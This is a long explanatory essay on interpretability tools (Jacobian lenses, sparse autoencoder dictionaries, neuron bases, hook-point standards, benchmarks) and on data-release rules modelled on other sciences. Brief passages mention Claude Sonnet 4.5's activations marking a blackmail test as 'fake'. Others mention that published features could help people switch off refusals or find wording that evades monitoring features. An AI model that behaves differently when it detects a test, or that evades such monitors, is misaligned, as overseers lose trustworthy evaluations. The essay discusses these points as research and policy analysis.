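Here *h* stands for the activations at that layer for one token, and *h*′ for those at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in *h* changes *h*′. E is the average over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. A researcher reads new activations by multiplying them by *J* and applying the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a score for every word.

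When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the model's layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model answered "6" instead of "8" when researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant".

A Jacobian lens is much easier to make and store than a dictionary. For a model with 8,192 activations per layer, *J* has about 67 million entries, one thirty-second of the 2.1 billion parameters in the dictionary above. Making it takes only 1,000 prompts, rather than the billions of tokens needed to train a dictionary. But it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, called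 it "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp", according to The Next Web.

### What a replication on an open model shows about Claude

Anthropic published code for the lens and, with Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models. It also invited outside commentaries, including one from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. An article on Hugging Face reproduces a smaller example.

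These replications are good evidence that the method works and that the patterns it finds are not unique to Claude. Nanda works for a competitor and used a model that anyone can examine, so an error in Anthropic's private software could not have produced the same result. If several unrelated models have the same kind of structure, Claude is more likely to have it too.

However, they cannot confirm Anthropic's reports about a particular Claude model, for example that Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations marked a blackmail test as "fake" before the model had written anything. Checking this requires the activations from that test and Claude's own matrix *J*, which has to come from Claude's weights.

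A failed replication would be hard to interpret too. The finding might be wrong, or it might hold only for models that are larger or designed differently. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a similar point about recent research on open models. Outsiders cannot know whether the techniques from that research apply to companies' unpublished designs, although testingthewaters expects that at least some do.

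### Two training runs, two dictionaries

A published dictionary would be most valuable if it listed the features a model actually uses, so that any competent team would find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this and found that separate training runs produce different dictionaries, even from the same data.

The training method makes this unsurprising. An SAE starts with random weights, and the loss rewards only a close approximation with few active features. If several sets of features do this about equally well, the starting weights can determine which set the SAE learns. One run might produce a single feature for dogs, while another produces separate ones for puppies and guard dogs.

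For some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues published several versions that differ only in their random starting point, so outsiders can measure the effect of the starting point without training anything. A researcher can match each feature in one version to the feature in another whose pattern points in the most similar direction. The share of features with a close match shows how far the two versions agree.

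Because of this instability, a feature's number, such as feature 50705 in layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, identifies it only within one file. Two groups that study the same model with different dictionaries can't simply combine their notes. If a dictionary has no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception in a way that the dictionary's training run missed.

Dictionaries also leave out part of what a model computes. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's approximation. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that converting such damage into lost computing power is difficult to do well, but agreed that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality. The methods have improved since then. For Gemma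 Scope 2, for instance, McDougall and colleagues gave a few dictionaries extra training to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

### Simpler tools as competitors

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using SAEs for practical tasks. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", but says the team still hopes the new set will be useful to others. Stanford researchers reached a similar view of SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour through its activations. Neuronpedia's collections include their work, whose title states that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

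These results mostly concern tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. A researcher who has labelled examples of harmful requests, for instance, will usually find it easier to train a small detector on them than to use a dictionary. A dictionary is more useful for exploring, because it contains candidate features that nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's decision to stop most of its research on SAEs but still publish a large set of them fits this view.

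Research on neurons, the individual units in part of each layer, poses a more serious challenge. Researchers moved to SAEs largely because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

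Several other groups came to similar conclusions in 2026:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those based on SAEs.
- Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.
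- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also published an atlas of its neurons.

Tigges and colleagues' result comes from one model, and larger models may be harder to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. A complete account of one prediction could therefore be very long, even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

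Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons have an advantage in a public archive because they are part of the model. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the same for everyone who downloads that model, so different groups can add to one record of it over many years. They don't have to train a dictionary first or agree on which one to use.

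### What lasts when the model or method changes

A feature dictionary stays accurate for its model, but it becomes less useful as researchers move on to newer models. A protein structure from the 1970s, by contrast, is still useful because the protein hasn't changed. Google DeepMind released dictionaries for Gemma 2 in July 2024 and for Gemma 3 in December 2025. Ten months later, Neuronpedia's list already included Gemma 4. Google keeps the Gemma 2 dictionaries online for people who still work with that model.

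An existing dictionary can save work when training one for a closely related model. McDougall and colleagues initialized their dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from those for the base versions, which made training faster and the two sets easier to compare. This works because a chat model is a base model with some further training. A new generation of models has different weights, so its dictionaries generally need to be trained from scratch.

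Methods change even faster. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced NLAs in May 2026, a tool for examining attention in June, the Jacobian lens in July and an improved version of the lens in October. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now concentrates more on monitoring models and investigating bad behaviour.

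Old dictionaries can still help in testing new methods. When Lin and Chanin gave SAE features to an NLA, its descriptions sometimes matched the passages that most activate the feature. They stress that the experiment was very unscientific. They could try it only because the features, passages and earlier descriptions were already public.

The main reason to keep a dictionary is that it is expensive to make and cheap to store. At 32 bits each, the trillion parameters of Gemma Scope 2 would take up about 4 terabytes. Even if researchers seldom use most of the files, storing them costs very little compared with training the dictionaries again.

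The 110 petabytes of activations are worth sharing while several groups are training on them, but few will be worth keeping for decades, because anyone with the model's weights and suitable text can produce new ones. If storing activations for 100 days costs a tenth as much as producing them again, the two costs become equal after about 1,000 days.

Descriptions need to be published with the passages they are based on. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. An earlier automatic description, based on what activates the neuron, does not mention "John". That description is incomplete, but later researchers can correct it with better methods if the archive also keeps the passages, the activation values and the exact version of the model.

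## Common formats, access points and checks

Two researchers can give the same model the same text and record different numbers for the same activations. The names of activations also differ. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, has two names for the activations that enter GPT-2's first layer: `hook_resid_pre` in older code and `hook_in` in newer code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code, uses other names, which vary between models. For example, GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.model.layers` (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

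The values can also depend on how the model is loaded. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that the library's older loading method changes a model's weights in several ways, while the newer one leaves them unchanged. One change subtracts the average from whatever a layer adds to the activations. Suppose a layer adds 3, 5 and 10 to three activations. The average is 6, so the changed version adds −3, −1 and 4. GPT-2's predictions stay the same, because each later layer subtracts the average before using the numbers. But a researcher who measures the size of the layer's contribution, as the square root of the sum of squares, gets 11.6 with the newer method and 5.1 with the older one.

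Some analyses need the changed weights, and others need outputs that match the original model exactly. Problems arise when people mix the two methods. Suppose a feature in an SAE multiplies the three activations above by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and becomes active when the sum passes 0.5. The sum is 1.3 with the original activations and 0.1 with the changed ones, so the feature is active only with the original activations.

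### Hook points

A hook point is a named place in a model's computation where researchers can read or change activations. A useful standard has to specify the exact place, the shape of the data and any changes to the weights.

TransformerLens originally gave all models the same hook points by rewriting each one in its own code. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this made new models slow to add and that any difference from the original could cause bugs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives an example from Mixtral, which sends each token to a few of its "expert" subnetworks. A tiny rounding error can change which experts the model picks, and the errors in the rewritten version's final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

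Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's code instead and uses a small adapter for each architecture to attach the standard names. It supports 48 architectures, while version 2.0 launched with about two dozen model families.

Dumas's nnterp does something similar on top of NNsight, the library behind NDIF. Researchers can use the same code, such as `layers_output[5]`, for more than 50 model variants. Each time a model loads, nnterp checks, among other things, that the activations have the right shape and that changing them affects the output. These checks caught a serious problem on the day it appeared. An update to Transformers made Llama and Qwen layers return their activations directly, instead of as the first item in a tuple. Code that took the first item still ran, but it could now get the activations for only the first text in a batch. Dumas says the update caused silent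 bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Shared names can't remove differences between models. In most models that TransformerLens supports, the hook for the input to attention reads the activations before a normalisation step. OLMo 2 has that step in a different place, so the hook with the same name reads a different quantity. DeepSeek R1 compresses part of its attention calculation, and TransformerLens leaves out some of the usual hook names for this model.

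### interp-engine

Neuronpedia released interp-engine, its own software for reading and changing activations, on August 31, 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that cover architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. interp-engine runs on vLLM, a fast program for running models, which by itself gives access only to the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer updates. interp-engine also has hook points for the multiple residual streams in some newer models.

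Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and of Transformers. It found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix them. Lin does not name the engines or describe the errors, so researchers can't tell from the announcement whether they need to repeat earlier work. But Neuronpedia has published the scripts, so they can run the comparisons themselves.

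These comparisons are a stronger test than checking TransformerLens 3.0 against nnterp. Both of those tools run Hugging Face's model code, so a mistake in that code would affect both. vLLM generally uses its own versions of the models, so it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

Lin reports that interp-engine processes over 40 times as much text per second as Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It ran the Jacobian lens on that model about seven times faster, with the same outputs. Much of the gain probably comes from vLLM, since Transformers isn't designed mainly for speed. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a rival tool also built on vLLM, reports speeds 8 to 44 times those of existing tools on a single GPU, but notes that a planned version of NNsight closes the gap. The 40-fold figure therefore doesn't show that interp-engine is faster than its closest competitors.

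*vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents another vLLM add-on, in which users write a configuration file listing the activations they want. An experiment written for one of these three tools won't necessarily run on the others, even though all three use vLLM.

### Files for dictionaries and circuit graphs

To reuse a feature dictionary, a researcher needs its weights and must know the exact model version, the hook point, the type of SAE and any changes made to the model's weights. SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, handles several types. Decode Research runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia, which relies heavily on the library, according to the January 2026 newsletter *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who want Neuronpedia to host their dictionaries therefore have a good reason to make them work with SAELens,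 although no one has declared it a standard.

Neuronpedia has a more explicit format for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model lead to its next word. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes templates based on Anthropic's file formats and a validator that lists errors and missing fields. Researchers can upload graphs from any software or model. Goodfire's researchers contributed a graph for GPT-2 small, and EleutherAI's contributed one for a small four-layer model.

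The validator only checks that a file has the right structure. A graph can pass even if every arrow in it is wrong.

### What the benchmarks measure

Testing whether an explanation is right is much harder, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Researchers have built several benchmarks that measure what a good explanation should make possible.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Some assess how well an SAE rebuilds activations or whether its features match known concepts. Others assess whether it separates related concepts. In one test, for example, the goal is to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features in nested groups, did slightly worse than other types on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts.

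*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six tests from SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to write. Part of the study used artificial activations made from 16,384 known patterns, so the right answer was available. One test measures whether deleting a few features removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. A perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On another test, scores often fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

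The tests also rank SAEs differently. Chanin measured the rank correlation between tests, which is 1 when two tests put the SAEs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.44 for four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for four similar ones. Researchers usually need to compare similar SAEs, so which one ranks best can depend on the test. The most reliable test used 113 datasets instead of the original five, but even it had trouble detecting small differences.

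Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They scored a circuit *C* by its faithfulness:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, and *N* is the full model. To get *m*(*C*), researchers keep the circuit's activations and replace all the others, usually with those from a different prompt. For *m*(∅), they replace every activation. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

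Earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so Mueller and colleagues defined a measure for each:

- CPR = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*
- CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*

CPR and CMD both cover circuits of many sizes, with size *k* measured as the share of the model's connections in the circuit. A high CPR means that a method finds the parts that help with the task, and a low CMD means that its circuits behave like the full model. If a circuit's faithfulness rises to 1.2 because it leaves out parts that make the model worse at the task, its CPR improves but its CMD worsens, since the circuit no longer matches the model. CPR might be preferable for studying how a model gets the right answer, while CMD is better for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

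MIB also tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold the variable with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method found the right activations, the model answers 32 instead of 42. On this test, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained with knowledge of the variable did best. Teams can submit new methods, and MIB scores them on a private test set so that teams can't tune their methods to the answers.

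*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. The table gives some of the methods' average scores. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model judged the text, and the top score is 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
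|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe, a simple trained detector | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a single ranking of interpretability methods would be misleading.

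Wu and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs scored poorly partly because of their labels. In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the site's forums, SAEs then steered about as well as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but not as well as prompting. The comparison is somewhat biased toward SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, while Wu and colleagues took a broad sample of concepts.

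### Two older file formats

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of molecular structures founded in 1971, spent decades replacing a file format that could not expand. The format put each piece of information in fixed columns on an 80-character line. An atom's *x* coordinate, for instance, always went in columns 31 to 38. This made the files easy to read, and many programs used the format for 50 years, according to RCSB PDB, which runs the archive's US data centre.

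But five columns for an atom's number allow at most 99,999 atoms, and one column for a chain's name allows 62 chains, one for each letter and digit. Larger structures, such as ribosomes, didn't fit, so for years the archive split them across several entries.

The replacement, mmCIF, labels each piece of information instead of relying on its position. A new type of information gets a new label in a shared dictionary, so programs can still find the older items. The archive has offered mmCIF files since the late 1990s and made mmCIF its master format in 2007. It stopped developing the old format in 2012 and has required mmCIF for new crystallography structures since July 2019. Entries deposited from July 21, 2027 will have longer identifiers and no old-format files, according to *Transition to Extended IDs and the PDB Beta Archive* from wwPDB, the international partnership that runs the archive.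 The change will have taken about 30 years, and programs that still read only the old format won't be able to open the new entries.

Astronomers had more success with FITS, the Flexible Image Transport System, which they designed in the late 1970s to exchange images on magnetic tape. Wells, Greisen and Harten published it in 1981, and the International Astronomical Union endorsed it the following year. A FITS file begins with a plain-text header that describes the data after it. Astronomers later added tables and other types of data as "extensions", which older programs could skip. Under the rule "once FITS, always FITS", revisions must keep existing valid files valid, so current software can still read images from the early 1980s.

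Because of this stability, FITS still has limits from the age of tape, such as eight-character names for standard header items. In 2015, a group of astronomers argued that it was poorly suited to very large datasets and complex descriptions of data. NASA chose a newer format, ASDF, for the Roman Space Telescope. Observatories can adopt a new format without making their old files unreadable.

### What to settle early

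Both formats were introduced early, but only FITS included a way to add new types of data and a promise to keep old files readable. Interpretability researchers could do the same for hook points now. A list that assumed one residual stream would already be out of date, but researchers can add new hook points without changing the meaning of existing ones. Waiting also causes problems, because silent bugs keep getting into published results and each new tool uses its own names for hook points.

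TransformerLens only partly follows the FITS rule. Its old hook names still work in version 3, but Larson lists their removal as a possible change for version 4. Removing them could break code used in older papers, but keeping them takes continuing work. Researchers can limit the damage by publishing the exact versions of the model and software they used.

It is too early to set standards for what counts as a good explanation. If a regulator had adopted SAEBench's full set of tests in 2025, developers might now be optimising for a score that ranks a perfect dictionary below flawed ones. The methods being tested are also still changing. Public benchmarks are still useful, as long as researchers can correct or drop faulty tests.

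Developers of popular software set most of these standards. Hugging Face's programmers choose the names inside the models, and Anthropic's file formats shaped Neuronpedia's graph templates. Decode Research has a particularly large role because it runs Neuronpedia, SAELens and interp-engine, and several of its staff helped write SAEBench. This lets the group fix problems quickly, but other researchers have no formal say in its decisions.

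No official body appears to have started work on a standard for hook points, feature dictionaries or circuit graphs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four general principles for explainable AI in 2021, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how a system reached its output. TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes broad approaches and leaves the choice of hook points and tests to developers.

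## Release rules and what they did in other sciences

Scientists often have reasons to keep their data to themselves. They may want to be the first to publish further papers based on it, and a company may be able to sell it. Crystallographers and geneticists overcame this reluctance by making release a condition of publication or funding. Economists have measured how later research changed when scientists gained easier access to genes, mice and cell lines. Their results help in judging whether AI developers should have to publish feature dictionaries.

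### How deposit in the Protein Data Bank became compulsory

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, and for nearly two decades crystallographers could mostly decide for themselves whether to contribute. Some published a description of a molecule without its atomic coordinates, so other scientists could neither check the structure properly nor build on it. At the end of 1990, the archive held 507 structures.

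Crystallographers themselves pushed for a rule on depositing data. According to *The data universe of structural biology*, Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals in the 1980s, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. After several years of committee work, the International Union of Crystallography published fairly mild guidelines in 1989. Researchers were supposed to deposit coordinates, but including the measurements behind them was optional, and researchers could ask the archive to delay releasing the files. Over time, virtually all journals that publish such structures made deposit a condition of publication.

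The requirements then became stricter. From the mid-1990s, journals and crystallographers worked towards releasing both the structure and the measurements on publication. Since February 1, 2008, new crystal structures have had to include the measurements, according to *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*. Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013), in *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, found that 99.8% of the crystal structures deposited between 2011 and 2013 included the measurements. They wanted scientists to deposit both by the time they submit a paper, so that reviewers could check the data before publication. The measurements also let later researchers improve old structures with better software.

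The archive grew about 27-fold in the 1990s, to 13,589 structures. But *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank on small-molecule drug discovery and development* lists five technical advances from the same period, including better X-ray sources and easier ways to produce proteins. The archive's history is good evidence that a rule can achieve almost complete compliance, but because of these advances it doesn't show how much extra research the rule caused.

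DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, later trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the archive, a use nobody had in mind in 1989. The program, which the company presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The archive had about 173,000 structures by the end of that year. A voluntary archive would probably have had fewer, and DeepMind would have had to collect the rest from individual laboratories.

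### Daily release of the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded mainly by governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, ran from 1990 to 2003. From 1992, its US funders gave laboratories six months to deposit new data. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda at the Trust's invitation and agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which laboratories would put new human DNA sequences online within 24 hours. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, the laboratories would also have no right to use the data first, and they pledged not to seek patents.

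*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked on the genome of a small worm. Worm biologists had shared unfinished data for years because it helped them catch errors and coordinate their work. Sulston and Waterston wanted the Human Genome Project to do the same.

Agreement was easier to reach because two funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Other countries had to accept the policy to stay in the project, and Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to conflicting national rules. US laboratories that did not comply could expect this to count against them in their next grant application.

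Daily release created a problem of credit because anyone could analyse a sequence and publish before the laboratory that produced it. The project revised its policy several times between 1998 and 2003 to explain how others could use the data while treating its producers fairly.

Journals and funders had little power over a company that did not need them. Celera, a private firm, began sequencing the human genome in 1999 with its own money. The journal *Science* published Celera's draft genome in 2001, even though readers could get the data only from the company and on its terms.

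### What Celera's contracts did to research on its genes

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera sold access to genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. Academics could also use the data for free in non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute it. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but some did not want to wait.

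Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. By 2009, diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap comes from differences between the genes rather than from Celera's contracts. The public project had given priority to genes with known medical importance, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for a gene's location and for how much scientists had written about it before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.26 per gene, or about 12% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank to 1.3 percentage points, about 22% of the average.

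Williams also followed each gene over time, using a model that can be written as:

*P*(*g*, *t*) = *a*(*g*) + *b*(*t*) + *β* · *C*(*g*, *t*) + error

*P* is the number of papers about gene *g* in year *t*. The term *a* covers everything permanent about a gene, such as its medical importance, and *b* covers anything that affects all genes in a given year, such as research budgets. *C* is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 once it is public. Williams estimated *β*, the effect of Celera's restrictions, at −0.109 papers a year. The average gene had 0.244 papers a year, so this is a drop of about 45%.

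A third comparison covered only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the earlier group does not seem to have been more promising. The later group soon caught up in papers per year, but for the rest of the decade, scientists knew of a link to a disease or other trait for a smaller share of its genes. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restriction and never making it up.

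Williams puts the overall reduction in later research and product development at 20–30%, although individual estimates range more widely. Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes.

The contracts affected even academics, who could use the data for free. Williams suggests that unclear terms put them off. One scientist was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies also had to negotiate a licence for anything they wanted to sell, often after they had paid for the research, and had to reveal their idea to Celera, a possible competitor.

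### Mice and cell lines

DuPont had rights over two widely used techniques for engineering mice. OncoMouse produced mice prone to cancer, and Cre-lox let researchers delete a gene in chosen tissues. According to The Scientist, the geneticist Klaus Rajewsky had to fill in a DuPont form each time a colleague asked for one of his mice.

In the late 1990s, NIH reached agreements with DuPont that let NIH-supported scientists use both techniques. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* said that DuPont could still earn money from commercial applications. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* reported that a separate agreement let the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository, breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

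Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. They linked engineered mice to the papers that described them, and compared how citations changed for papers on mice covered by the agreements and papers on other mice. For example, if annual citations rose from 10 to 14 for the first group and from 10 to 11 for the second, the estimated effect would be 3 citations a year. According to Williams, an early version of the study found that the agreements increased citations by 20–40%. The published version found that the agreements also brought in new researchers and led to more varied work, and that scientists did not create fewer new mice.

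Materials that are already available can still benefit from moving to a better repository. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three collections of biological materials that moved to the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a large non-profit repository. Two moved because the institutes that held them had funding problems, and one because the scientist in charge changed jobs; none moved because its contents had become popular.

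Furman and Stern matched 108 papers that described these materials with 108 similar papers from the same journals. The move increased citations by 57–135%, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 40% in the first years and more than 125% after ten years. *How research goes viral* (Dizikes, 2012) reports gains of 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for papers in less well-known ones.

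The papers linked to ATCC already had about twice as many citations as the others, but the method controls for such permanent differences. Scientists might also have cited these papers instead of similar ones, without doing any more research. To test this, Furman and Stern looked at related papers by the same authors and found that citations to those rose too.

Before the move, scientists could already request the materials, and no patents or restrictive contracts covered them. ATCC added identity checks, long-term storage and delivery to anyone who ordered. The checks mattered because dozens of supposedly different cell lines had turned out to be contaminated with HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells. Requiring researchers only to put a file online may therefore bring smaller gains than requiring them to send it to an archive whose staff check and maintain it.

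### Why gene patents seem to have mattered less

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or product development. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some examiners approve more applications than others, so whether a gene was patented depended partly on which examiner happened to review the application.

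This result fits the Celera study because a patent and an access contract restrict different things. An inventor must describe an invention publicly to patent it, so scientists could read and study a patented gene's sequence. Celera made scientists accept its terms before they could see the data. DuPont's forms likewise controlled who could receive a mouse, and the ATCC study involved no ownership claims. Williams also cites surveys of biomedical researchers, in which restricted access to materials, data and software seemed to change which projects they chose.

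Difficulty getting the gene data or the mouse was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than someone else's ownership of it. The studies cover different genes and materials, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, an AI company could keep its rights to a dictionary and charge commercial users without much harm to research, as long as researchers could download it under short, clear terms.

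### Research code

Journals, conferences and funders could require researchers to release the code behind an interpretability paper. Others could then check the result and look for bugs that change activations without stopping the program. Releasing the code carries little risk of misuse. Some of it could help people remove safeguards from an open-weight model, but methods for doing that are already public.

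Journals don't always enforce such rules when an important company is involved. In May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, although it normally expects authors to share code. After many scientists protested, the company released the code in November, along with weights for academic use. *Science* made a similar exception for Celera in 2001. AI companies also publish much of their interpretability research on their own websites, where journal rules don't apply.

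### Dictionaries for open models

The case for compulsory release is strongest for publicly funded dictionaries of open-weight models, because anyone with the model can use them immediately. Funders and programmes that give researchers free computing time already have the power to enforce release. They could withhold part of a grant, or count an unreleased dictionary against the next application, as happened with genome data.

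The main danger of releasing a feature dictionary is that someone could use it to find the features involved in refusing harmful requests and switch them off. The dictionary adds little to this risk, because anyone who can switch features off already has the model's weights and can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it.

A useful rule would cover more than the dictionary's weights. It would also cover the passages and activation values behind each description, the exact version of the model and the settings used in training. These are the equivalent of the measurements in crystallography, which crystallographers made compulsory almost two decades after they began with coordinates. Funders should also pay for an archive that tests whether the files load and produce the expected values, since the ATCC study suggests that checking and upkeep account for much of the benefit.

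Researchers who make dictionaries will want credit, and some will want time to write their own paper before others can use the dictionaries. A year's delay may be reasonable for a protein structure, but Google DeepMind released its two sets of Gemma dictionaries only 17 months apart. Waiting a year would therefore use up much of the time when most people are interested in a model. A delay of a few weeks or months, followed by a requirement to cite the dictionary, would be a better compromise.

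### Dictionaries for closed models

AI companies pay for their own research on closed models, so public funders can't demand the results. Large customers, especially governments, could ask for dictionaries in their purchasing contracts. A regulator with the legal power could make release a condition of selling a model.

A dictionary for a closed model would help researchers less than one for an open model, because they could not apply it to new conversations without the model's activations. They could still read the passages that activate a feature the company calls "deception" and judge whether the name fits.

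Publication also carries more risk than it does for an open model:

- The passages could expose private or copyrighted text from the training data. A company can mostly avoid this by choosing passages from public text instead.
- People trying to get past a company's safeguards could learn which features its monitoring system might use, and look for wording that doesn't activate them. Without activations they would largely be guessing, and the company could keep its choice of monitored features secret.
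- The dictionary's weights reflect how the model arranges concepts internally, which might help a competitor. The company could withhold these weights and publish only descriptions and passages, but outsiders could then no longer apply the dictionary to activations that they obtained later.

A general duty to publish every dictionary is hard to justify at the moment. Most of the benefit also depends on access to activations, and researchers disagree about whether dictionaries are the best tool. A company could also comply by training a cheap, poor dictionary.

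It would make more sense to require companies to release the evidence behind particular claims. If a company tells customers or a regulator that its model is safe partly because certain features stayed inactive during a test, it should release those features, their values in the test and the passages that activate them. Journals similarly require scientists who publish a protein structure to provide the data that supports it, but not everything in their laboratory.

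### Activations on agreed inputs

A developer could also run an agreed set of prompts and hand over the activations from a few named hook points. A buyer or regulator would be most likely to require this, and a journal could ask for it when a company publishes a finding about its own model. Outsiders could then check specific claims, such as Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations marked a blackmail test as "fake".

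The files would be manageable, at about 8 gigabytes per layer for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, given a model with 8,192 activations per layer stored at 2 bytes per number. This would be too little data to train a good dictionary but enough to apply an existing one or test a simple detector.

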